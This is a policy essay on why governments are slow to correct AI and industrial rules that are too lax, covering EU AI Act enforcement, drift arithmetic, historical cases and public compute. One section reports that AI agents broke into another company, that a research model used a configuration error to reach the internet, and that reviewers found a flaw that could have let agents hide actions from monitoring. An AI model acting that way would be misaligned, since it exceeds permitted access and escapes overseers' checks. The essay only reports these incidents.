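An administration that had sided with the industry against state laws was now investigating it. Public opinion explains this better than retaliation does, since the FTC pursued OpenAI as well as Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a poll in which 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. But an investigation need not end in a penalty, and Anthropic's record share sale three weeks later suggests that investors didn't expect an expensive one. The FTC's chairman also sat on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulating it.

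The European Commission has stronger powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it from the European market.

A company could pay the largest of these fines with about eleven days' revenue. Having to withdraw its model would hurt it more, but that would also hurt European users and the businesses that have built products on the model, and the United States might retaliate with tariffs. Companies can also withhold products before regulators act. In 2024 Apple delayed its AI features in the EU and Meta withheld some of its models, and both blamed European regulation. The Commission will therefore find it easiest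 to demand information, which takes nothing away from users, and hardest to force a popular model off the market, unless an accident has already turned the model's users against the company.

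## Why mistakes that favour business are slower to correct

A regulator who is afraid to ban a popular AI model can allow it for now and ban it later if it does harm. Incremental policymaking relies on such later corrections, so it is safe only if governments correct rules that are too lax as well as rules that are too strict. A smoke limit can be so strict that a mill pays for filters that prevent almost no illness, or so lax that people fall ill needlessly. Loosening a strict limit pleases investors, but tightening a lax one costs them money, so officials who depend on their investment have a reason to delay it.

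If officials correct mistakes that hurt business faster than mistakes that benefit it, policy gradually becomes laxer, even when no official wants lax rules. According to Blokland, Lindblom considered business the most important of the many veto powers in a polyarchy, and thought it could obstruct policies on pollution, energy shortages and the distribution of income. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared this to Catch-22, since democracy suffers when business gets its way and the economy suffers when it doesn't.

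Officials are also more likely to hear about mistakes that hurt business than about mistakes that favour it. The mill's owner knows what the filters cost and will tell the minister, but people with bronchitis may not know that smoke caused it.

### The arithmetic of drift

Suppose a smoke limit is always either too strict or too lax. In any year, the government loosens a strict limit with probability 0.5 and tightens a lax one with probability 0.1. Each correction overshoots into the opposite error. A strict limit then lasts two years on average and a lax one lasts ten, so the limit is too lax five-sixths of the time.

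In the long run, the limit must switch from lax to strict as often as it switches back. If L is the share of time it is too lax, then 0.1 × L = 0.5 × (1 − L), which gives the same answer, L = 5/6.

| Yearly chance of loosening a strict rule | Yearly chance of tightening a lax rule | Average life of a strict rule | Average life of a lax rule | Share of time too lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 years | 2 years | 1/2 |
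| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 years | 10 years | 5/6 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 20 years | 100 years | 5/6 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 years | 2 years | 1/6 |

The share of time a government is too lax depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A government that makes both corrections ten times more slowly is too lax for the same share of the time, but each lax period lasts a century on average.

The model assumes that the probabilities never change, that the government learns nothing from earlier errors and that no limit is ever right. The last assumption is the least realistic, but the drift doesn't depend on it. Suppose every correction gets the limit exactly right, but each year new machines and medical findings have a 0.1 probability of making a right limit too lax and the same probability of making it too strict. With the original repair rates, the limit is right five-elevenths of the time, too lax five-elevenths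 and too strict one-eleventh.

The model also measures the years spent in each kind of error rather than the harm done. If a year of being too strict did five times as much harm as a year of being too lax, the two errors would do equal harm in the long run.

A bigger difficulty is knowing which rule is the mistake. If scientists have overestimated the harm from smoke, the supposedly lax limit may be the right one. A government that switches between the two limits at the same rates would then have the right one five-sixths of the time, and its reluctance to upset investors would have saved the public from an expensive error.

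Fear of blame can also make officials too strict. Victims of a harmful medicine will blame the regulator who approved it, while patients who die waiting for a good one may never know it existed. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, however quiet they were. The ban was still in force in June 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to repeal it. For most of that time no American company was building such an aircraft, so the ban put few jobs at risk. Officials worry much more about losing investment they have or expect than about investment that a rule prevented from the start.

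### Lead, banks and the ozone layer

Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, after General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that made the compound. The manufacturer suspended sales the following May. A committee appointed by the surgeon general examined about 250 men, including drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It also asked for more research, because the harm might take years to appear. Sales resumed that year, and for the next four decades industry paid for most of the research.

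The suspension lasted about a year. The federal government waited until 1973 to order refiners to reduce the lead in petrol, and the final ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Americans' average blood lead level fell by 78 per cent between the late 1970s and about 1990.

Officials had some excuse for the delay, since the men the committee examined had looked healthy and strong evidence of widespread contamination came only in the 1960s. But industry controlled the research, which helped keep officials ignorant. The car industry also helped end the delay, because it needed unleaded petrol. Car makers were about to install catalytic converters, which lead ruins, to meet the 1970 Clean Air Act.

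The loosening of American bank rules is a less clear case. After the 2008 crisis, Congress required stricter supervision of banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In May 2018 it raised the threshold for automatic stricter supervision to $250 billion, with votes from both parties. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked Congress for a higher threshold, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and the bank failed the next day. Two other large banks failed within two months.

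A Federal Reserve review blamed the bank's managers and its own supervisors, and found that looser rules and a less assertive approach after 2018 had impeded supervision. The old rules might not have saved the bank, because it had lost money on bonds when interest rates rose, and the regulators' stress tests at the time largely ignored that risk.

In July 2023 regulators proposed raising large banks' capital requirements by about 16 per cent. Banks campaigned against the plan, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision announced a smaller increase, of about 9 per cent for the biggest banks. Regulators had not adopted even the smaller increase when the administration changed in January 2025. This delay fits the theory, but the earlier history doesn't. Congress tightened the lax rules of 2008 within two years of the crash, but took eight years to raise the $50 billion threshold,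 even though Barney Frank, who had helped write it into law, came to think it was too low. A disaster can make officials correct a lax rule quickly, at least while voters remember it.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued to grow. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted wider limits until 1986, when it backed an international agreement. In 1987 countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a ban, which took effect in rich countries in 1996.

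DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, but they cost more, so few customers would have bought them while CFCs were available. Historians disagree about how close the substitutes were to being ready in 1986. DuPont had cut back its research on them when it thought regulation was unlikely, which suggests that the threat of a ban helped produce the substitutes that made the ban acceptable. Governments seem to correct lax rules faster when some firms profit from the correction, as car makers did from the switch to unleaded petrol.

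These histories can't show how common the drift is, because each is well known as a case of lax regulation. A fairer test would be to take all the rules one agency made in a given period, ask independent experts which were mistakes, and compare how long the mistakes lasted when they favoured business and when they didn't.

### Europe's postponement

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, lending, policing and safety components in products such as medical devices. Developers of these systems have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were to begin in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late, that member countries had been slow to set up authorities, and that starting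 on time would have made compliance much more expensive.

These are good reasons, since a company can't easily prove that it meets a standard nobody has finished writing. But the EU corrected this problem quickly, and in the direction business wanted. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The change took effect six days before most of the duties would have begun. Like the New York legislators who weakened the RAISE Act, the EU loosened its rule before anyone could see how it worked. The change was also part of a wider effort to simplify EU law. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists ten simplification packages since February 2025, on subjects from farming to chemicals.

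The Commission had wanted the duties to begin once standards were ready, or by the new dates at the latest. The law instead made those dates fixed, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies therefore know when to comply, but they get the full delay even if the standards arrive early. The effect will last much longer for some systems, because a developer that puts a system on the market before the duties begin can generally keep selling it without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hiring program launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years.

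The same law also made some rules stricter. It banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a general-purpose image tool breaks the ban if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the developer hasn't taken adequate measures to prevent it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Negotiators also simplified, but refused to drop, a duty to register systems that developers had judged not to be high-risk, according to the law firm Freshfields.

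The ban followed an international scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had produced such images of real people, including a fake picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini. It applied from 2 December 2026, within about a year of the scandal, which is fast for the correction of a lax rule. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, because voters were angry, few respectable investors stood to lose, and companies such as Google could keep selling image tools if they added safeguards.

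Enforcement of the EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes started slowly. On the first day, nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. But the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta that day what they were doing about such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

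The postponement is therefore moderate evidence of drift in AI policy. It is weaker evidence about frontier companies, because the high-risk duties fall mainly on firms that sell systems for particular uses. The EU did not postpone its power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and that power began in August 2026.

### Mistakes that nobody can reverse

Trial and error fails completely if an error becomes permanent before anyone corrects it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments could permanently lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. He considers an agreement under which countries ban training above a set amount of computing power, put large clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres, and restrict research that would undermine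 the limit.

Such an agreement has to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but a few chips can run the finished model. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make restraint harder. He rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. The last group includes more efficient training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. He considers companies' political influence reversible and society's dependence on AI difficult to reverse, and thinks each makes the other worse. If Lindblom is right, companies' influence may matter more than its rating implies,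 because it can delay action until something irreversible has happened.

Slow correction makes irreversible harm more likely. Suppose that, in the model of drift, a lax rule also has a 0.02 chance each year of causing irreversible harm. If the government has a 0.1 chance each year of tightening a lax rule, one lax period in six ends in such harm, compared with one in twenty-six if the chance is 0.5.

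Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. In the example, a lax rule lasts ten years on average. After ten years at the lowest rate, a model that takes 59,000 chips to train today would take one. Progress may slow well before then, but if it doesn't, a limit on computing power would come too late.

He therefore recommends less burdensome steps now, including tracking chips and requiring developers to report what their models can do. He admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. His argument is persuasive if AI could cause a catastrophe, but the same reasoning could justify restrictions indefinitely, since no date would ever be clearly safe. Excessive strictness can also do permanent harm, as when people die because a medicine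 was delayed.

Some of Barnett's proposals would also deepen governments' dependence on a few firms. To make chips easier to track, he suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases and encouraging them to rent computing from large cloud companies instead. Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft would gain customers, and officials would have another reason to treat these companies carefully.

### Companies that correct themselves

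In 2026 OpenAI accepted considerable delay and expense to correct some of its own mistakes. In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run of such training on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that new security requirements delayed research, and that monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. But OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stresses that the company did not pause all research, training or products.

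OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October after an eleven-day pause, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It also cancelled the October release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed safety and honesty tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

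These corrections took days or weeks, much less time than any legislature would need. If a monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI also expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. In 1926, by contrast, leaded petrol went back on sale while its long-term effects were still in doubt.

OpenAI's pauses show that a profitable mistake can end quickly, though they don't refute asymmetric correction, which is a theory about governments. One reason OpenAI acted quickly is that much of the harm from this mistake fell on OpenAI itself. Its agents had attacked another company, which exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and investigations. It could also keep selling its existing models during the pauses. The makers of leaded petrol, by contrast, suffered little from the harm that lead did to children. An AI company will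 probably likewise be quicker to fix a model that embarrasses it than one that slowly harms people who can't trace the cause.

OpenAI also decided for itself when the danger had passed. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI risks, had found weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

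Anthropic loosened its own rules that year. In 2023 it had promised to pause developing more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 it dropped that promise, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for the change is that if only the most careful company stops, less careful ones will take the lead. But the leading companies are usually close together, so the new condition excuses Anthropic from pausing in most situations it is likely to face.

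No government asked for the change, and a pause would be expensive for Anthropic even if no competitor threatened it. A law requiring every frontier company to pause under the same conditions would remove much of that expense, but the fear of lost investment that makes lax rules slow to correct would also make such a law hard to pass.

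## Public compute and public AI: can states reduce their dependence?

Such a law would be easier to pass if governments depended less on the companies it covered. Several governments are now paying for their own AI computers, and Swiss public universities have trained a large AI model. In 1977, Lindblom suggested remedies for dependence on business in general.

### Lindblom's remedies

Lindblom rejected central planning but, according to Blokland, wanted to mix markets and public control differently in each industry. Governments already buy roads, rockets and housing without planning how firms produce them. In one mixture Lindblom described, they could buy many other goods this way and resell them to consumers. A government that wanted fewer large cars on the road, for example, would order fewer than drivers wanted and resell them for more than it paid.

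A government that tried to steer AI as a customer would still have to offer firms inducements to sell, but it could decide what it was paying for. Its influence would depend on its share of a firm's sales, so it would have to spend far more than the Pentagon's contracts with the labs are worth.

Lindblom also wanted the public to have more say over corporate decisions. He argued that managers make many choices that costs don't determine, so firms could make those choices more democratically without becoming less efficient. He thought the obstacles were immense. In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI restructure. One of their conditions was that a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent could halt the release of a model. This was a small step toward public control, but the committee's members don't answer to voters, and the condition applies only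 to OpenAI.

### Five kinds of proposal

Present proposals for AI range from buying computers to taking over a company:

- Public compute is computing capacity for AI that a government owns, or pays for and allocates.
- A publicly built model is one that a public body has trained, whether or not it runs a service for the public.
- A public AI option is a model or service that a public body provides alongside private ones, much as a town can have both a public library and bookshops.
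- A state shareholding gives the government part of a company, as with the American stake in Intel.
- Public ownership of a lab would put a whole AI company under state control. No government has done this with a frontier company.

A country can adopt one of these without the others. Britain, for example, lets private start-ups train their models on public computers.

### The main programmes

The American programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), mostly gives researchers access to existing computers, data and models that belong to universities, federal agencies and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads it, counts more than 25 private partners, which according to GovExec (2026) include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the programme began as a pilot in January 2024 and served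 about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 NSF announced $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre in San Diego. The money pays for coordination and user support, not a large new computer.

California's 2025 safety law, SB 53, also provides for a public cloud computing cluster called CalCompute. According to California Compute, a website run by the project's supporters, the cluster must include a "fully owned and hosted" platform, if possible within the University of California. But the project can start only when the legislature funds it, which it had not done by May 2026. Without that money, the state can't appoint the 14 people who are supposed to design CalCompute and report by 1 January 2027. In the summer of 2026, a private group was asking for donations on the funding site Manifund to write the report itself.

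Britain has gone further with its AI Research Resource (AIRR), two supercomputers that researchers and start-ups can use free of charge: Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The first stage cost £250 million, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promised more than £1 billion to increase capacity from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" by 2030. One exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations per second. The roadmap also promised up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh that would serve other sciences as well as AI. The government planned to open it in 2027, but EPCC (2026), which will run it, now expects it to begin service in early 2028.

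The European Union has the largest plan and the least certain budget. In July 2026 it invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres that companies would lead. The EU and 18 member states would buy computing time from them. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity* gives the sums for each project:

| | Medium-sized projects (up to 4) | Large projects (up to 3) | EU total |
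|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, each | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Second phase, each | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |

Member states would match the EU's €5 billion, and the Commission hopes for at least €20 billion from private investors. But only the first €1 billion of EU money is firm, as Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which governments have not yet agreed on.

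The EU's original deadline for AI gigafactory bids was 12 November. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reports that nobody had applied three weeks before that date. Bidders often wait until the last days, so this doesn't prove that companies had lost interest. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said member states had asked for more time to arrange money and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). She added that an earlier, informal call had attracted 77 proposals. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the EU moved the deadline for large projects to 3 December and then to 30 December. The deadline for medium-sized projects is now 4 February 2027.

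In September 2025, two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an AI model they trained on the centre's Alps supercomputer. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone can download Apertus, and its developers published the training data and methods, which frontier companies generally keep secret. The developers compared it mainly with other open models, and it was well behind the best commercial models of the time.

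### One public computer and one private one

Isambard-AI has 5,280 AI chips and a 5-megawatt site, according to Computer Weekly. By early 2025, xAI's private Colossus data centre in Memphis had about 200,000 chips, mostly of the same generation, which is about 38 times as many.

| System | AI chips | Compared with Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | equivalent of about 5,000 | 0.9 times |
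| Isambard-AI | 5,280 | 1 |
| Alps, Switzerland | more than 10,000 | 2 times |
| Large EU gigafactory, planned | at least 100,000 | 19 times |
| Britain's AIRR, planned for 2030 | equivalent of about 106,000 | 20 times |
| Colossus, early 2025 | about 200,000 | 38 times |

The British figure for 2030 is a twentyfold increase on 5,280 chips, based on the assumption that Isambard-AI supplied nearly all of the AIRR's 21 exaFLOPS in 2025. The EU's chips will be newer and faster, so the table understates what a gigafactory could do.

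Britain therefore plans to have about half as much public computing power for AI in 2030 as xAI had at one site in 2025. Companies will also have more by then. In the same roadmap, the government predicted that demand for computing at the frontier would grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. If public capacity grows twentyfold over the same period, the ratio of capacity to demand will fall by a factor of 500. The forecast may be far too high, but even if demand grew only a hundredfold, Britain would be further behind than it was in 2025.

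### Which dependence would shrink?

Public compute helps most with independent research, because researchers who rely on companies may lose their support by criticising them. Before *Politics and Markets* appeared, Lindblom had long been discussing funding for environmental research with the oil company Exxon, on behalf of the Yale institute he directed. After publication, Blokland writes, Exxon broke off contact without explanation. Exxon may have had reasons unrelated to the book, but a researcher who wants to criticise AI companies still has reason to prefer computers that those companies don't provide. Isambard-AI meets this need better than NAIRR, which relies partly on contributions from the companies.

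Britain has also guaranteed computing capacity to its AI Security Institute. The institute can use it to develop tests and run openly available models without asking anyone, though it still needs a company's cooperation to examine an unreleased model. More computers would not have helped Australia learn about the Medicare breach sooner, because OpenAI had the records.

Public compute does little to reduce a state's dependence on growth. By the government's count, private companies had invested £44 billion in British AI data centres in the year before the roadmap, while the government was offering up to £2 billion for public computing over about five years. The roadmap also planned new inducements for private investors through AI Growth Zones, where the government would help data centres get sites and electricity.

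Kalecki thought public spending could free ministers from worrying about business confidence. Public compute would have to be much larger to do the same. Even with private money making up two-thirds of it, the EU's €30 billion package is about a twentieth of what large American technology companies planned to spend on data centres in 2026 alone, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*.

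Public computers may also make governments more dependent on chip companies. The Commission signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories. In January 2026 Britain announced £36 million to expand Dawn with AMD chips, partly to diversify its technology, according to DSIT's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*. A second supplier helps if Nvidia raises its prices, but not if Washington restricts exports, as President Trump has threatened to do. Britain also plans to rent some of its capacity from cloud companies, in a market that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate.

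The gigafactories come closest to Lindblom's market steered by government purchases. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), an announcement by the EU's supercomputing body, describes public money as an "anchor customer" that reduces the risk for investors. Agence Europe reports that France has promised to order €100 million of computing for its public services, including research and hospitals, if a gigafactory is built there. Such orders steer production if the buyers can decide what the computers do and who uses them, but they are only a subsidy if the companies would have built the same data centres for the same customers anyway.

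### Owning part or all of a company

Governments can also buy into AI companies. Britain has a £500 million fund, Sovereign AI, to back domestic start-ups. University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* reports that successful companies can get up to a million chip-hours on Isambard-AI. A million chip-hours would occupy all 5,280 of the machine's chips for about eight days. If some of these companies grow, Britain may have more suppliers to choose from. But ministers will also have public money and their own reputations invested in them, so they may regulate these companies more gently.

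Volkswagen shows the danger of a state owning part of a company. The German state of Lower Saxony holds 20 per cent of the votes in Volkswagen, and its premier sits on the supervisory board. In 2015, after Volkswagen admitted cheating in emissions tests, the premier, Stephan Weil, sent the company a draft of his speech to the state parliament about the scandal. He said he only wanted the company to check the facts. Lower Saxony would have depended on Volkswagen's jobs even if it had owned no shares, so the shareholding gave it some influence but also a second reason to protect the company.

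Taking over a whole lab would give a government direct access to the lab's unreleased models and records, which public computers can't provide. It would not remove the need for private investment elsewhere in the economy, and the lab's researchers could resign. A government that owned a frontier lab would also be regulating itself. The United States had this problem with its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress divided the two jobs between separate bodies in 1974.

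For most governments, requiring AI labs to report information would be much cheaper than owning a lab to get it. Ownership makes more sense if the government also needs to decide whether the lab should train or release a model, and can't enforce that decision by law.

### The case for a public option

In *The Public Option* (2019), the legal scholars Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott defend public services, such as post offices and swimming pools, that compete with private ones. Private companies can stay in business, but people who dislike their prices or terms can use the public service instead.

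A public AI service could give a government the same choice. If a company refused to supply a hospital system on acceptable terms, the hospitals could switch to the public service. Running the service would also teach officials what AI costs and how it fails, which would help them judge companies' claims. Similarly, Franklin Roosevelt wanted public power projects such as the Tennessee Valley Authority to serve as a "yardstick" for private electricity prices. A public developer could also do work that companies find unprofitable, such as training a model on languages with few speakers. Apertus, for example, covers Romansh, which about 60,000 people speak.

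The public option is most convincing for routine public services. A tax office that wants to sort letters, for example, may not need the best model. The public option is least convincing where governments fear falling behind a rival, because they then want the most capable models.

### Cost, lag and racing

A public model that is far behind commercial ones may attract few users, and catching up is expensive. A large gigafactory would have enough chips to train a frontier model, but one project would need most of them for months, and the EU wants its gigafactories to serve many companies and researchers. Governments also have to keep replacing their computers. In 2025 the British government warned that most of its public research computers would reach the end of their service lives within 18 months.

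Governments can avoid much of this cost by adapting an open model instead of competing at the frontier. They can use public computers for testing, research and routine services, which requires steady funding more than enormous computers. But they would still depend on the developers of open models, who may stop releasing them.

A government that does want a frontier model faces a different objection, that another well-funded competitor would make companies race faster and spend less time on safety. Isambard-AI is too small to put pressure on xAI, but a public lab with 100,000 chips might not be. As a public programme grows, its models lag less but it may add more to the race, so no size avoids both problems. A government could reduce its effect on the race with rules that reserve part of its capacity for safety research and require its own developers to pass outside tests before releasing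 a model. If it also hopes to beat China or the United States, it will be tempted to relax those rules.

### Subsidy and political control

The AI Now Institute objects that companies have persuaded governments to treat large-scale AI as worthy of exceptional public support. It argues that states and local communities stand to lose billions of dollars through tax breaks for data centres, with little proof that they benefit. It would prefer public support for innovation that isn't centred on AI. A government that still wants public compute can reduce the subsidy by owning the platform, buying chips from several suppliers and making sure its software runs on all of them. CalCompute's design provides for public ownership, but the programme has no money.

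Public control also carries risks, because a minister who decides who gets computing time could reward friendly researchers and turn away critics. NAIRR's new centre already supports the White House's Genesis Mission, a programme for AI in science, and Britain plans to direct more of its computing towards national priorities. Elected governments may reasonably decide how to spend public money, but researchers who study the government's own use of AI need some protection. An independent body could allocate part of the capacity on scientific merit and publish its decisions.

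Such a body would still need money from the government. Britain's Conservative government announced the Edinburgh supercomputer in 2023. Labour shelved it in 2024, saying its predecessor had never set the money aside, and revived it in 2025. Many researchers who can't count on a public computer will rent from the companies whose power it was supposed to reduce.
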